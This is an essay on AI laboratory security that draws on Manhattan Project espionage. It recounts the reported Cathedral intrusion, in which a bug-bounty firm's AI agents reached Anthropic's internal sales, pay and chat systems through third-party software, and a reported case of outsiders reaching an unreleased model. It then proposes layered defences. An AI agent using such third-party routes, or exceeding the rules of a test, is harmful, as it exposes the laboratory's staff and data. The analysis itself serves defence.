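The project's leaders partly focused on the wrong threats. General Groves told Congress after the war that the security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. Groves had also worried a lot about Congress discovering the project's budget. The army and the FBI shared responsibility for catching spies and got on badly. The 1,500 leak investigations did not make up for missing two physicists who were spies, though it isn't clear that agents would have caught one of them, Fuchs, if they had spent less time on sermons.

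### How much time the spies saved

The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1949 copied the American plutonium design. The historian David Holloway judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean the spies saved them two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they sent, but he accepts that the stolen designs removed a lot of uncertainty.

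*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans towards Holloway's view, reasonably arguing that a design is easier to check than to invent. Having the same design from two sources also made the Soviet leaders more confident that it wasn't an American trick.

Even a small gain may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening. So the essay argues that the Korean War might have started later, or not at all, if the spies had failed.

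### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Soviet Union got its pages gradually, through couriers. Today an intruder could copy 10,000 pages, or about 30 megabytes at three kilobytes a page, in a quarter of a second over a fast connection. Even RAND's strict limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would delay the same theft by only about three days.

Stolen weights also take much less work to use than the bomb design, which Soviet scientists could not use until they had built reactors and factories. A stolen training method is more like the bomb design, because it also takes more work to use.

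However, AI secrets lose their value faster than nuclear secrets did, and the gap between rivals is smaller. The basic plutonium design was still useful many years after 1945, while rivals have matched leading AI methods within about a year. If China is only about three months behind, spying could not save it two or three years of catching up, although stolen methods could help it take the lead.

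The Manhattan Project also had no customers. An AI company has to run a public website, hire salespeople and connect its product to other companies' software, so it can't isolate the whole organisation. Its employees can resign and join a competitor, which wartime soldiers could not do. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the atomic spies acted mostly out of ideology, while money and national loyalty seem likelier motives in a private AI company.

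The comparison partly holds. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's good uranium ore, and the Soviet Union would have struggled to separate enough uranium for a simple bomb from its poor ore. But that ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the stolen design showed how to use plutonium in a bomb. The theft therefore weakened the controls on materials, and stolen algorithms could weaken controls on AI chips in the same way.

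### The Cathedral intrusion

A more recent case tests how well a core holds up when its surroundings are weak. In October 2026 the security firm Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Most of what is public comes from an article in The Washington Post, which reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report.

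Cathedral's agents used flaws in other companies' commercial sales and administration software, which Anthropic and many other businesses use, rather than attacking the core. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how, in less than 12 hours, the agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Some of those messages discussed advanced AI models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's article.

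The two companies mostly agree about which systems the agents reached, but not about what it means.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Less than 12 hours | Several days of failed attacks on its own software came first |
| What the agents reached | Sensitive internal systems, including chat messages | A "limited set" of sales, staff and IT systems, but no weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude |
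| Detection | No public account | Monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day |
| Conduct | Kept its access to data to the minimum, in line with good research practice | Broke the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done |
| Meaning | A "wake-up call" for every American company | Cathedral exaggerated the threat to national security |

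Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how the intrusion is described. Cathedral sells security tools and had just raised $160 million, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*. Its founders had worked for the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Anthropic, and at least three federal agencies have hired the firm. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reason to play down the intrusion.

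The most useful independent opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at Cognition, another AI company, who read the report at the Post's request. According to 凤凰网's summary, Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought every company struggles with the risks of connecting outside software to its own systems, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

The case clearly supports the argument about weak outer systems. Attackers who reportedly failed for days against Anthropic's own software got in quickly through somebody else's. It also shows that protecting weights and source code can leave other valuable information exposed. A chat message can contain an algorithmic insight, though nobody has said publicly how much technical detail the messages contained. The pay records and job offers would be useful to a rival recruiter or a spy.

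But defending the core may well have worked. If Anthropic's account is right, intruders inside its business systems did not reach the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether a barrier stopped them, Anthropic cut them off or they chose not to continue. An intelligence service would not have reported itself, and could have waited quietly for months. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*), but it noticed only "some" of Cathedral's activity at first.

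Anthropic had trouble at the edge earlier in the year too. Fortune (2026) first learned of Claude Mythos from details in a publicly accessible database. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a group of outsiders reached the model itself in April by guessing its online location and using one person's access through a contractor. If the report was right, that case is more serious than Cathedral's, because the outsiders didn't need to steal the weights to use a model that belonged in the core.

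### Protecting in layers

The two sides of this debate are partly talking about different things. Stewart and Moynihan objected to excessive secrecy, meaning too many markings, restrictions and people with clearances. Those who worry about outer systems mostly want ordinary security, such as good logins and prompt software updates. A laboratory can secure all its systems this way and still limit secrecy to a narrow core, because updating the sales department's software doesn't make anybody take secrets less seriously.

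Suppose the laboratory from the opening section has 1,000 staff. It could protect what it holds in three layers, each adding to the one before. The times in the table are guesses.

| Layer | What it covers | People affected | Extra time per person per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Everything, including sales, pay records and the chatbot's customer accounts | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 83 hours |
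| Middle | Most unpublished methods, training code and notes of research meetings | 150 | 30 minutes | 75 hours |
| Core | Weights of the best models, results of the largest experiments, the main data pipeline and the systems that control access to them | 30 | 2 hours | 60 hours |

The total is 218 hours out of an 8,000-hour working day, or 2.7%. If the laboratory made all 1,000 people follow the rules of all three layers, it would lose about 2,580 hours a day, nearly a third of its working time.

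The basic layer would include physical security keys for logging in, training on how recruiters and spies approach people, and checks on what each piece of outside software can access. Staff would notice the checks most. For example, a salesperson might have to wait a week for approval to connect a new scheduling tool to the company calendar, or do without a familiar tool while its supplier fixes a flaw. After the Cathedral intrusion, Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed it was fixed. Published papers need only backups and protection against tampering.

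The middle layer is roughly ISL2, with a few stricter rules for the most sensitive notes. Researchers would ask for what they need instead of browsing other teams' files. The other 850 employees would no longer see much of the research, and some of them might have had useful ideas about it.

People in the core would bear by far the heaviest burden. They would need a second person's approval for many tasks, work in particular rooms on isolated computers, and accept closer vetting. They might be unable to publish for a while, or to show a future employer what they had done. They would lose 155 minutes a day, about a third of their working day. If their work sets the pace for the whole laboratory, the laboratory's slowdown could be much closer to a third than to 2.7%. The laboratory should spend money to save them some of that time, for instance by hiring staff to handle file transfers and installing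 good AI tools inside the isolated network.

The defence contract needs its own compartment under the ministry's rules. The laboratory should keep the compartment's team small and its general research outside the compartment, because clearance requirements could exclude foreign colleagues from work that doesn't need clearance.

Layers can't stop someone like Fuchs, who has a legitimate reason to be in the core. At Dean's rate of 0.5%, there is a 14% chance that at least one of the 30 people in the core is compromised. That is much lower than the 99% chance among 1,000 people, but still too high to rely on trust alone. The laboratory would therefore need to watch for unusual behaviour inside the core as well as at its edge.

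### Keeping the boundary up to date

If the laboratory reviews its list once a year, a new result that belongs in the core will wait an average of six months before anyone adds it. DeepSeek took about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, so a yearly review might protect a new method only after rivals have it. A monthly review cuts the average wait to about two weeks. Researchers should also be able to protect a result temporarily on the day they get it, since they will usually be the first to see that it matters.

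Controls are harder to remove than to add. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, warns other scientific fields that "once the controls come in, they don't go away fast". A manager may be blamed for releasing a secret too early, but not for keeping one too long.

Automatic release dates help with this. If a laboratory adds n secrets to its list each month and keeps each for L months, the list will settle at:

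number of secrets = n × L

If five secrets are added each month and each expires after six months, the list holds 30, whereas it would grow to 600 under the ten-year period that US officials normally use. Somebody could extend an item, but they would have to give a reason and set a new date. Weights need a different trigger for removal, such as the release of a comparable open model. Items taken off the list don't have to be published.

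The laboratory should also test whether the layers are separate. It could give outside testers an ordinary sales account and ask them to try to reach anything on the core list. Both sides should first agree in writing what the testers may open and what they must report, as the dispute with Cathedral shows.

If the laboratory can't afford all three layers, it should probably cut back the middle one first, because many of the methods it protects will not stay secret for long. The basic layer protects everything else, and if the laboratory neglects it, an intruder may be able to reach the core through the sales department.
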